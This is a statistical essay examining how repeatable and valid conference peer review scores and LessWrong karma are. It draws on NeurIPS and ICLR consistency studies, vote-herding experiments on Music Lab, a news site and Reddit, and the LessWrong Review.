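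Huang first fits a model in which a paper's hidden quality plus reviewer noise determines each score, treating each year separately because ICLR kept changing its rating scale. This gives ρ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the paper. The data don't identify reviewers, so the model counts a reviewer's harshness as noise. A second model then predicts the decision from the average and spread of a paper's scores. Finally, Huang simulates two new sets of reviews for every paper that received a decision, runs both through the second model, and counts how often the decisions differ.

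| Year | Papers with scores | ρ | Reviewers per simulated committee | Estimated disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 489 | 0.58 | 3 | 19.7% |
| 2018 | 969 | 0.43 | 3 | 25.1% |
| 2019 | 1,555 | 0.48 | 3 | 22.8% |
| 2020 | 2,561 | 0.44 | 3 | 22.8% |
| 2021 | 2,974 | 0.38 | 4 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 0.47 | 4 | 22.4% |
| 2023 | 4,919 | 0.43 | 4 | 23.3% |
| 2024 | 7,262 | 0.41 | 4 | 23.8% |
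| 2025 | 11,513 | 0.43 | 4 | 24.2% |

These disagreement rates look similar to the ones NeurIPS measured, but a disagreement rate depends on the share of papers accepted, and ICLR accepts a larger share, between 31% and 43% of papers with a decision. To test the method fairly, Huang set the acceptance rate in the 2021 simulation to match NeurIPS and excluded withdrawn papers from both sides of the comparison. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

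| | NeurIPS 2021, measured | Simulated, three reviewers | Simulated, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 26.6% (23.6–29.8) | 24.0% (22.5–25.6) | 21.9% (20.3–23.4) |
| Flip rate | 50.6% | 45.7% | 41.6% |
| Committee correlation | 0.586 (0.54–0.63) | 0.603 (0.575–0.630) | 0.669 (0.643–0.693) |

With three reviewers, chance could explain the difference between the simulated and real results (p ≈ 0.15). With four, which was probably the usual number at NeurIPS 2021, the simulated committees agree significantly more than the real ones did (p ≈ 0.008).

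Huang offers two possible reasons why the simulated disagreement rate is lower than the measured one. First, ICLR's public scores are the final ones, given after reviewers have read the authors' reply and each other's reports, so any convergence counts as quality in the model. The same problem may have affected the 2014 variances. Second, the simulation accepts every paper above a fixed cutoff, which leaves out the area chair's judgment. When Huang treated everything the decision model couldn't predict as random, the simulated disagreement rate for four reviewers rose from 21.9% to 25.7%, close to the measured figure.

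Random decisions by area chairs could therefore explain the low disagreement rate, but not the high committee correlation, which depends only on reviewers' scores. Convergence within committees is a better candidate explanation for the correlation, although ICLR and NeurIPS may have attracted different ranges of papers.

Another of Huang's tests is less informative than it looks. For each of 18,740 papers with at least four reviews, Huang split four of the actual reviewers into two pairs and ran each pair's scores through the decision model. The pairs disagreed 29.6% of the time, compared with 29.4% in the simulation. But both pairs had taken part in the same discussion and read the same author reply, so any convergence would have affected them equally. Huang had also fitted the model to these scores, and acknowledges that a close match between the two rates was almost guaranteed.

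The comparison with NeurIPS can also show that reviewers are not much more reliable than Huang's estimates suggest, but not whether they are considerably noisier. When Huang set ρ to 0.7, meaning much more reliable reviewers, the simulated disagreement rate fell to 11.5%, which the NeurIPS data clearly contradict. Setting ρ to 0.2 gave 25.6%, which fits the data well.

### Has review become less consistent?

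Submissions to ICLR grew 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, but Huang's figures don't give much support to the idea that growth on this scale has made review more random. Many researchers suspect it has, because conferences must recruit less experienced reviewers or give the existing ones more work.

With committee size held at two reviewers, the estimated disagreement rate rose by 0.62 percentage points a year (p = 0.017). But the share of papers withdrawn before a decision also rose, from zero in the 2017 data to 25.3% in 2025. Leaving out withdrawn papers, which mostly had low scores, raises the disagreement rate, as it did at NeurIPS in 2021. When Huang included them, the estimated increase was only 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

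ICLR also moved from about three reviewers per paper to about four in 2021, which makes decisions more repeatable. With each year's actual number of reviewers, the rise is 0.25 points a year, again not distinguishable from zero. The share of variation due to the paper shows no clear trend either.

A disagreement rate can also rise without reviewers becoming noisier, if more papers score close to the acceptance threshold. In 2021, 30.4% of ICLR's accepted papers had an average score within a quarter point of the threshold.

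The rating scale also affects how much reviewers appear to agree. In 2020 ICLR let reviewers choose only 1, 3, 6 or 8, and 23.7% of papers received the same score from every reviewer. In 2021, with ten options, 4.7% did. The coarse scale made reviewers look more unanimous, but it also discarded information. When Huang converted the 2021 scores to the four options of 2020, the estimate of ρ lost about two-fifths of its precision.

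Huang calculates that, with nine yearly figures, the tests would reliably detect only a trend of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, so disagreement could have risen by four points over the period without being detected. The analysis is also a recent preprint by one independent researcher, who discloses writing the analysis plan after fitting the models. Together with the similar results from NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, it is still decent evidence against a dramatic rise in disagreement up to 2025. It doesn't cover 2026, when NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions, according to Arbuzov and colleagues.

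Reviewers' use of language models may eventually make these trends harder to interpret. Huang cites an estimate that language models substantially modified about 10.6% of sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews. So far, the data show little more than that reviewers' stated confidence hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, their scores might agree more often, but partly because of the model's output. A conference could then look more consistent without getting better at finding good papers.

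### How often two reviewers put papers in the same order

Disagreement can also be measured from the reviews themselves, without using acceptance rates or committees. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025 to create a human benchmark for AI models that rate research ideas. Most were in computer science, with some in physics, medicine and social science.

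They took pairs of papers from the same conference and compared, for example, the first reviewer's score for each. If one paper scored higher, they checked whether the scores from another reviewer position, such as the third, put the pair in the same order. This happened 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The published margin of ±0.1% comes from repeating the analysis with 1,000 random choices of reviewer positions, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from which conferences were in the sample.

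Bao and colleagues regard 61.0% as a minimum for human agreement. The two papers in a pair usually have different first reviewers, so one harsh reviewer can reverse their order. Having one person read both papers would avoid that problem. The sample may also understate agreement because the public NeurIPS reviews are mostly of accepted papers, which differ less in quality than submissions as a whole.

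Converting the 61.0% into a correlation makes the different studies easier to compare. If scores follow a normal distribution, two judges with correlation r put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 61.0% corresponds to an r of about 0.34. This is only approximate, because real scores are whole numbers with many ties.

| Evidence | Who is compared | Approximate r for single reviewers |
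|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, fitted variances | Mostly reviewers on the same committee | 0.46 raw, 0.50 calibrated |
| NeurIPS 2014, duplicated papers | Separate committees | 0.25–0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021, duplicated papers | Separate committees | 0.26–0.32 |
| ICLR 2017–2025 (Huang) | Reviewers on the same committee | 0.38–0.58 |
| 46 conferences (Bao and colleagues) | Reviewers on the same committee | 0.34 |

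Reviewers on separate committees agree less than most single-committee estimates suggest. The separate-committee figures better predict the result of a rerun, because a rerun would bring in new reviewers who have never spoken to the original ones. A correlation of about 0.3 means that roughly 70% of the variation in single scores would not carry over to a new reviewer.

### Reviewers in other fields

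Reviewers disagree in other fields too. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research in the United States. They had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications, with several reviewers for each one. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications, which means an r of about zero.

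That result sounds much worse than anything at NeurIPS, but every application had eventually won funding, so they were all fairly strong and there was little difference in quality for reviewers to agree on. If NeurIPS had kept its 2014 reviewers but received papers with a tenth of the variance in quality, the fitted r would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.09 even though the reviewers were just as good. The study is better evidence that reviewers can't reliably rank good applications than that they can't tell good ones from bad.

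The ALMA observatory in Chile used to have expert panels review requests for telescope time, and now has applicants rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues summarise an analysis of 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews under the new system. The applicants' rankings varied about as much as the panel members' scores had before discussion. However, no one sent the same proposals through both systems, and ALMA began hiding names when it switched, which could also have changed the amount of disagreement. This is still some evidence that opening review to all applicants need not make individual judgments much noisier.

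### Authors disagree about their own papers

Conference reviewers are often rushed, and some know little about a paper's exact topic. If this fully explained their disagreement, people who knew the papers thoroughly should agree much more. A survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors allows a partial check. The organisers asked everyone who had submitted two or more papers to rank them by scientific contribution. As they report in Communications of the ACM, co-authors who ranked the same two papers put them in opposite orders about a third of the time.

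Authors and the conference disagreed about as often. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in about a third of cases. In 7% of their rankings, authors expected the conference to be more likely to reject the paper they considered better.

Agreeing on two pairs out of three corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 by the same conversion as before. This is higher than the correlation between reviewers, as one might expect from people who spent months on the work and discussed it with each other, but it is still far below 1. Two papers by the same authors are often similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank than two random submissions, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well co-authors agree.

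The organisers suggest that judging papers may have "no objective right answer". The survey fits that view but doesn't establish it, because co-authors rarely contribute equally to every joint paper and each may favour the one they led. Authors are also biased towards their own work in general. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, even though the survey had told them that the conference usually accepts about 21%.

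After seeing the reviews, about half of authors said their opinion of their own paper had changed, among both accepted and rejected papers, and over 30% said their opinion had improved. So even the people who know a paper best can change their minds about its value, and some apparent disagreement between reviewers may be uncertainty that each of them would admit to.

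## What happens when a voting site starts from different early votes?

LessWrong voters can see a post's running score, so the first few votes may sway the later ones, and the same post could end with a very different score if voting started over. Sociologists have measured this kind of effect by rerunning a music chart, and two research groups have placed random votes on busy news sites.

### Eight copies of one music chart

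For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a site for teenagers and young adults. They could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

A fifth of the participants were in an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. They also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds were eight runs of the same chart, with the same songs and the same kind of listeners.

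Salganik and colleagues did this twice. The first experiment had 7,149 participants and showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second had 7,192 participants and listed the songs in each world in one column, with the most downloaded at the top.

A song's market share is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if a single song has everything. Their measure of unpredictability compares the same song across worlds:

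u_i = average of |m_ij − m_ik| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Here m_ij is the market share of song i in world j. If a song has 4% of downloads in one world and 1% in another, that pair of worlds contributes 0.03. The song's unpredictability is the average over all 28 pairs of worlds, and the figure for the whole experiment is the average over the 48 songs.

Some of this variation would occur by chance, without social influence, because a world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. To allow for that, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how far the halves differed. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). In both experiments, downloads were also distributed more unequally among songs in all eight worlds than in the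 independent group.

Songs that did well in the independent group tended to do well in the worlds too. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between varied most in rank and could end up almost anywhere. The best songs varied most in market share, because a good song could be a modest success or a huge one.

Both inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second experiment, when the site sorted songs by downloads. Sorting makes the download counts harder to ignore, but it also puts popular songs where people look first, so the experiment can't separate these two effects. The participants also changed, from 36% female to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect. LessWrong's home page resembles the second experiment more than the first, because karma helps determine a post's position.

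Music Lab measures a song's quality by its popularity among people choosing alone. The experiment can show that seeing other people's choices made the rankings differ from those produced by independent choices, but not whether the independent choices were good.

### One false vote on a news site

Downloading a song for yourself differs from judging it for others. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested actual votes in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. MIT News reports a total of 101,281 comments. The site didn't sort comments by score, so a false upvote could not move a comment up the page.

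The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely, in relative terms, to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Comments with a false upvote finished with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

False downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seem to have thought the score unfair, and the two roughly cancelled out.

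A false upvote could raise the final score by bringing in more voters or by changing what voters think. Suppose ten readers upvote a comment and five downvote it, for a score of 5. If a false upvote doubles the turnout without changing anyone's opinion, the score becomes 20 − 10 = 10. If turnout stays the same but two of the downvoters change their minds, it becomes 12 − 3 = 9. Extra turnout inflates a total like karma but adds real judgments, while changed opinions make each vote less informative.

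The experimenters could partly separate these effects because they observed the same users voting on many comments. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that false votes drew attention and increased voting, but there was little sign that they attracted a different type of voter, such as people who habitually upvote. The proportion of upvotes changed even within groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinion was a significant part of the effect, but doesn't claim it was the whole effect.

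Muchnik and colleagues detected herding in some topics (politics, business, and culture and society) but not in others (economics, IT, "fun" and general news). The economist Matthew Jackson suggested to MIT News that subjectivity or emotion might explain the difference. If so, a post about an interpretability method might be less prone to herding than one about AI policy. But "fun" is subjective too, and herding is harder to detect in a category with few comments, so this is weak evidence about alignment posts.

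### Reddit gave a different answer on downvotes

Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether the positive bias was specific to the site that Muchnik and colleagues had used. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest post and, after a delay of zero to sixty minutes, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on fast-rising posts.

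| Experiment | Sample | Final score after a false upvote | Final score after a false downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No significant change in the average | −37.4% |

The 11% increase for posts is an average, so a few very popular posts can have a large effect on it. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper about the same posts, reported that at least half of posts ended with a score of 2 or less. A false upvote did not change the median score, while a false downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. But posts with a false upvote were 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, so an early upvote seems to have helped some posts that were already capable of becoming popular.

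The comment results are less reliable. The program should have produced three groups of about equal size, but 35,704 comments had a false upvote, 31,830 had a false downvote and 28,952 had neither. Random assignment would almost never produce such large differences. Either the program did not assign comments evenly or some were lost later. If the losses depended on the vote, the 37.4% could be badly off. The paper's introduction also gives the sample as 128,316, which is the number you get by counting the downvoted comments twice.

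Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the effect on posts, and probably the effect of downvotes on comments too. Reddit ranks posts by their votes, and by default it shows only the top 200 comments in a thread. One downvote may be enough to push a new comment out of sight, and readers can't correct the score of a comment they never see. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues used, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so readers could still see it and vote it back up. This plausibly explains why the two sites differed, but Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position in its thread, so they couldn't test it.

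They also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people rated the same social media posts in different orders. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences led to highly inconsistent outcomes. A random order produced the least biased ratings, but people saw a lot of uninteresting posts.

Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. For Reddit posts, a vote cast an hour after publication had nearly as much effect as an immediate one, but for comments most of the effect was gone after an hour.

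The effects also varied between communities. Upvotes had a significant effect in 22% of the 500 most active subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities), downvotes in 21.6%, and both in only 5.4%. With so many tests, some of these results will be due to chance. The number of submissions a subreddit received did not predict whether it herded, so LessWrong's small size is not a good reason to assume it is more or less prone to herding than Reddit as a whole.

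### Do early mistakes correct themselves?

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that early accidents usually wear off. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) asks what happens when a worse option, A, gets an early lead over a better one, B. Here "better" means that at least half of people would choose B if they could not see what others had chosen. A can keep its lead permanently only if social influence is strong enough to satisfy this condition:

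P(next person chooses A) ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the first group happened to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose A. A still has a majority, but a smaller one, so the following group feels less pressure to choose A, and B eventually takes the lead.

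Van de Rijt re-examined six experimental studies and found that people's responses were too weak to keep the worse option ahead. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another line. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, 37% of their answers were wrong, compared with 9% when one earlier person gave the right answer. In the Music Lab data, including a later experiment in which the researchers swapped the popularity counts of good and bad songs, van de Rijt found that the errors were still shrinking when the experiments ended. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option ended up dominant every time.

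Salganik and colleagues, however, doubted that more participants would have changed the results much, because their unpredictability measure stayed fairly stable as people arrived. But a slow correction can look like stability over a few hundred people.

This kind of correction can be too slow for a forum post. In van de Rijt's example, suppose 19 of the first 20 people choose A, and everyone after them sees the running total. A's expected share is still about 72% after 40 people and falls below half only after about 105. The gap between A's current share and its natural 15% shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. Votes on a post are not choices between two options, but a post with 40 voters could easily drop off the home page before such a correction had got very far.

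Van de Rijt's argument also applies only where an option's popularity doesn't affect people's access to it, which the paper says excludes cases of limited shelf space and unequal media attention. A ranked home page is a form of limited shelf space, and a LessWrong post that sinks quickly may never reach the readers who would have corrected its score. The argument fits best where people read a post regardless of its karma, such as when they follow the author or find a link to it elsewhere.

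### The coin-flip test on LessWrong

Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment with votes on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The closest is an informal test with comments, which gwern began in February 2012 and described in *LW anchoring experiment*. Another user had noticed that the first comment on many of LessWrong's top posts began with "upvoted". The comments may have caused the high scores, or good posts may have attracted such comments.

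To find out, gwern set up a second account and flipped a coin after publishing each new post. The account commented "Upvoted" with a generic reason such as "very interesting" if the coin landed heads, and "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not enough math" if it landed tails. The account did not vote. gwern recorded each post's karma after thirty days and recruited a few other authors, bringing the sample to 17 posts.

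| First comment | Posts | Mean karma | Median karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" | 8 | 44.0 | 35.5 |
| "Downvoted" | 9 | 20.8 | 19 |

One post with 120 karma accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the mean for the "Upvoted" group falls to 33.1. A rank-based test gives p = 0.11 with the post and p = 0.20 without it. gwern still took the result as some evidence of an effect, arguing that only an implausibly large effect could have reached significance with so few posts. That seems fair, but it also means the experiment was too small to distinguish a moderate effect from none. An 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase would require nearly 300 posts, judging by how much karma varied within each group.

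The test also had no group of posts without a planted comment, so it can't show whether praise raised karma or criticism lowered it. The "Downvoted" comments ended with about −6 points on average, while the "Upvoted" ones stayed near zero. At least some readers downvoted the unsupported criticism, much as users of the news site had corrected false downvotes.

Gwern tested the influence of a stranger's written opinion, which may be stronger or weaker than that of a score beside the title. Later descriptions can make the test sound more relevant to voting than it was. TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, for example, describes the second account as randomly upvoting and downvoting posts.

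### What LessWrong users made of the evidence

LessWrong users have argued about the Muchnik experiment at least twice. *Meta*, the post that opened the earlier discussion, pointed out that the news site did not sort comments by popularity, so the bias should be worse on a forum that does.

One reader defended paying attention to the existing score. They would upvote a good post containing maths they couldn't fully follow if it had three upvotes, but not if it had three downvotes, because those probably meant that someone had found a mistake. Another reader replied that a voter's job is to provide information, and that a vote based only on other votes perpetuates an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own knowledge.

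Deferring to people who know more is often a sensible way to form a belief, but it is a bad way to produce a score, because later readers will count the copied votes as if they were independent. A reader who sees three upvotes can reasonably trust them and then not vote.

Other participants doubted that they herded at all. One tried to allow for the score and judge independently, so saw no problem. Another belonged to a "smaller contrarian herd" that votes against what it sees as the majority's excesses. But people's impressions of their own voting aren't very reliable. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users thought social influence had little effect on how they voted.

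In the later discussion, TurnTrout complained that the site displays a comment's author, karma and agreement score above its text, so readers see how others judged the comment before they can judge it themselves. The main proposal was to hide the scores for the first hour. The Reddit results suggest that this might work for comments, where the influence of a vote had mostly faded after an hour, but that an hour would be too short for posts.

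habryka, one of the people who run the site, objected that readers need the score to decide what to read. A participant who reads perhaps 10% of what they scroll past made the same case: hiding karma would break the main thing people use the site for. This is a real conflict, because the score guides readers' attention and also influences their votes. One participant proposed separating the two jobs by counting only the votes of people who had not seen the score, or at least giving them a different weight.

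Hiding scores could also prevent corrections. One participant described regularly "rescuing" posts and comments with unfair early downvotes by casting a strong upvote, often removing it once other people had voted. This requires seeing the score, and it can matter a great deal because the site by default hides posts with −5 karma from its list of all posts. Others said that high karma made them look harder for a serious flaw, because a mistake in a popular post misleads more people. Habits like these would weaken herding, but we can't tell from the discussion how common they are.

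### Would alignment forums herd more or less?

Specialist readers probably have firmer opinions than the average visitor to a news site, which should make them harder to sway. The lack of detectable herding in IT and economics is weak evidence for this. LessWrong users also know about the bias and discuss it. The site has offered some protection as well. In 2013 it shrank the score of a new discussion post to a dot, and it had a setting called AntiKibitzer for people who did not want to see social signals. One user explained in *Meta* that this protection was incomplete, because scores still appeared on the page the user went through to reach the posts.

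On the other hand, alignment posts attract few voters, so each early vote makes up more of the total. Some votes are also much larger than any in the experiments. A strong upvote from a member with 25,000 karma adds 10 points, which a newcomer's post might otherwise take days to collect. The EA Forum post *Revisiting the karma system* makes a related complaint that concentrated karma lets a fairly small number of people influence which posts and comments others see. Early votes also affect how many people read a post and what they expect from it.

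gwern's 17 posts allow a rough estimate of how much this would matter for consistency. Suppose half of all posts get a lucky early vote that raises their final karma by 25%, the average effect in the Muchnik experiment, and that a rerun would hand out the luck afresh. That luck would account for only about 3% of the variance in karma, measured on a logarithmic scale because the effect is a percentage. At NeurIPS, by comparison, more than 40% of the variance in committees' average scores did not carry over to the second committee.

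So one ordinary vote would hardly change how repeatable karma is. Five independent chance effects of the same size would together account for about 14% of the variance, and one that doubled a post's karma would account for about a quarter. These figures come from a small sample of posts from 2012 and leave out every other source of noise, such as who is online. An early strong vote worth 10 points could plausibly double the karma of a post that would otherwise have finished with 15 or 20, but both large experiments used one-point votes.

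## Do the scores predict what is valued later?

Testing a filter's validity requires a separate measure of merit, preferably one made after people have had time to use the work. Citations are the usual measure for NeurIPS papers. The closest equivalent for LessWrong posts is the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on which older posts proved most valuable.

### Review scores and citations at NeurIPS

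In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, including those outside the duplicate-review experiment. They measured a paper's impact as log₁₀(1 + citations), so going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers, looking for similar titles with the same contact author, and found 680. Other venues had published 427 of these, and the rest existed only as preprints or files online.

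| Papers | What reviewers rated | Correlation with impact | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Overall quality, 1 to 10 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact, yes or no | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| 680 rejected | Overall quality, 1 to 10 | 0.22 | 0.038 |

The quality score had no detectable relation to later citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

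Even the correlation of 0.22 is weak, since scores account for only about 5% of the variation in impact. Some rejected papers later received hundreds or thousands of citations, and one has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Selection by the conference may explain much of the unfavourable result for accepted papers. Nearly all of them have high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation smaller, as it probably did for the funded NIH applications.

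It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that scores and impact are normally distributed with one straight-line relation between them, and that the conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score. The standard deviation of scores is then about 49% of its full value among accepted papers and 73% among rejected ones. If u is that fraction and ρ is the correlation across all submissions, the correlation within the group is

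r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Even if reviewers ranked strong and weak papers equally well, the correlation would be lower among accepted papers. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies a ρ of about 0.29, which predicts a correlation of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The measured value is lower, at 0.051, but given the standard errors, the gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). So the data don't clearly show that reviewers are worse at ranking strong papers than weak ones.

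Still, the scores predicted citations poorly. The two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014. If citations perfectly reflected what the committees agreed on, the same formula gives a correlation between scores and citations of up to about 0.48 among accepted papers. The actual correlation was about a tenth of that. Either reviewers' shared idea of quality has little to do with what gets cited, or citations depend mostly on other things.

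Both are plausible. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations miss a paper's use in industry, influence on policy and effect on public understanding. The reviewer instructions also treated impact as a separate question from quality, and gave the example of a technically strong paper that is unlikely to lead to much further research. A reviewer could follow these instructions and give high scores to papers that few people would cite.

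Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of the rejected papers, and many of those probably never appeared anywhere. If those unpublished papers also had the lowest scores, the true correlation between scores and citations among rejected papers is stronger than 0.22. Appearing at NeurIPS also brings a paper readers, who may then cite it, so citation counts can't show whether the conference was right to accept one paper and reject another.

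### Why reviewers' confidence did better

Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper did. Confidence depends partly on the paper, since the two committees' confidence ratings correlated at 0.39. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

Topic could be an alternative explanation. A paper in a crowded area has more potential citers and is more likely to get reviewers who know the literature well. Those reviewers would be more confident about the paper whether or not it was clear.

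Part of the advantage of confidence ratings over quality scores may also come from how the conference selected papers. It selected mainly for quality, which narrowed the range of quality scores much more than the range of confidence ratings. The estimated correlation between quality and impact across all submissions is 0.29, which is no worse than the 0.25 for confidence.

### How the LessWrong Review works

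Each winter, LessWrong members review posts from the year before last. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, announced in December 2023, the organisers asked them whether a post had helped them think better and whether it had withstood further scrutiny. One organiser justified the exercise in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* by saying that people often read the site when slightly bored at work, so upvotes tend to reward exciting posts and comments tend to reward controversial ones.

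In the Review, members nominate posts, then write public reviews of the nominees, and finally vote. In recent years a post has needed at least one review to reach the final vote. Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, members nominated 339, and 168 reached the final vote. Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, members nominated 671, and 196 reached the final vote. In that Review, 363 people voted, and the results came out in 2026.

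The final vote uses quadratic voting, in which stronger votes use disproportionately more points. Each voter has 500 points. In the first Review, one member spent 465 of them to give a single post −30. That fits a rule in which the first unit of strength takes 1 point, the second takes 2 and so on, because the numbers from 1 to 30 add up to 465. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists three standard positive votes: "good" (+1), "important" (+4) and "extremely important" (+9). Under this rule, a +9 vote takes 45 points, so a voter can cast at most eleven of them.

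The Review therefore differs from karma in useful ways. Voters compare many posts at once, have to ration their strongest votes, and can read reviews written long after the initial excitement. But many of the same people take part in both systems. Only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. According to *2020 Review*, anyone registered before 2020 could vote that year, but the team would give more weight to members with at least 1,000 karma when choosing posts for books and other collections. In the 2024 Review, the team multiplied each vote by the member's strong-vote power, which depends on karma.

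### Karma against the 2018 Review

LessWrong users appear to have published a correlation with karma only for the first Review. According to *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible members voted on 75 posts, with a median of 17 voters per post. One user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its vote total in the Review. Without "Affordance Widths", a post that many voters marked down because of its author, the correlation rose to 0.425.

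Both figures are imprecise because there are so few posts. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.54 for the first and 0.22 to 0.60 for the second. Karma and the Review almost certainly agree to some extent, but the agreement could be slight or fairly strong.

Karma had a correlation of 0.46 with the posts' ranks in the Review, as opposed to their totals, and posts with higher karma tended to rank better. When users plotted the data, the relation looked roughly linear up to about 150 karma and much less clear above that. One of them saw this as weak evidence of an information cascade among the most popular posts.

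There are other explanations. Until June 2018, every vote counted at full strength, which could have inflated the scores of popular posts from the first half of the year. Another user thought the relation held up well apart from three extreme posts. A relation also nearly always looks weaker within a narrow range of scores, as with the accepted papers at NeurIPS. We can't distinguish between these explanations using a graph of 75 points.

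The Review is also noisy. Its organisers estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points could move a post about ten places. Two or three people voting moderately strongly, or one person voting very strongly, could make that difference. The organisers trusted the order to within about ten places and thought the posts at the very top were unlikely to change much. They offered no calculation, but their estimates suggest that some of the disagreement between karma and the Review comes from noise in the Review.

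Voters may also have been influenced by who wrote the posts. One organiser worried that the vote had ranked posts more by prestige than by truth or usefulness. The organiser doubted that "Affordance Widths", which received about −140, would have done so badly if voters had not known who wrote it. If karma and the Review favour well-known authors to a similar degree, agreement between them is weak evidence of merit.

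### Reasons the true relation could be higher or lower

At least two things could have raised the correlation. Some of the Review's voters had presumably upvoted the same posts in 2018, and might like them for the same reasons a year later. One member asked for the voting page to show their own past karma votes, to remind them what they had thought of each post. Karma also keeps changing, so the scores in the comparison include votes cast long after publication, possibly during the Review itself.

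Exposure also links karma to later votes, because posts with high karma stay on the home page for longer and people can only vote for what they have read. In the first Review, about 71% of possible votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1. Additional voters would therefore have tended to raise a post's total, just as additional readers tend to raise its karma. For the first half of the voting period, the organisers mistakenly listed posts in a fixed order, and the first fifteen or so attracted 15% to 30% more voters than the others, which gives an idea of how much visibility matters.

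Other things could have lowered the correlation, in particular that the comparison includes only finalists. The thousands of posts that nobody nominated probably had low karma on average, and most would probably have done badly in a vote. Leaving them out narrows the range of karma. If the standard deviation of karma among finalists was half that among all posts, a correlation of 0.4 among finalists would correspond to about 0.66 overall, by the formula used above for NeurIPS. That ratio is only an illustration, but the effect could clearly be large.

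Because of how posts were nominated, the low-karma finalists may also be better than most posts with similar karma, which would make karma look less informative than it is. A popular post can get nominated because many people remember it, but an obscure one probably needs somebody who found it especially valuable. The NeurIPS study would have had the same problem if it had included only the rejected papers that somebody later championed.

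habryka wrote after the 2019 Review that the results of both the first two years had shown little correlation with karma. He took this as a sign that the Review was worth the effort, because a vote that simply reproduced the karma ranking would add no information. That is right as far as it goes, but a vote full of random noise would also have a low correlation with karma. Nor does "little" describe 0.355 to 0.425 very well, since those figures are higher than any that Cortes and Lawrence found for review scores and citations.

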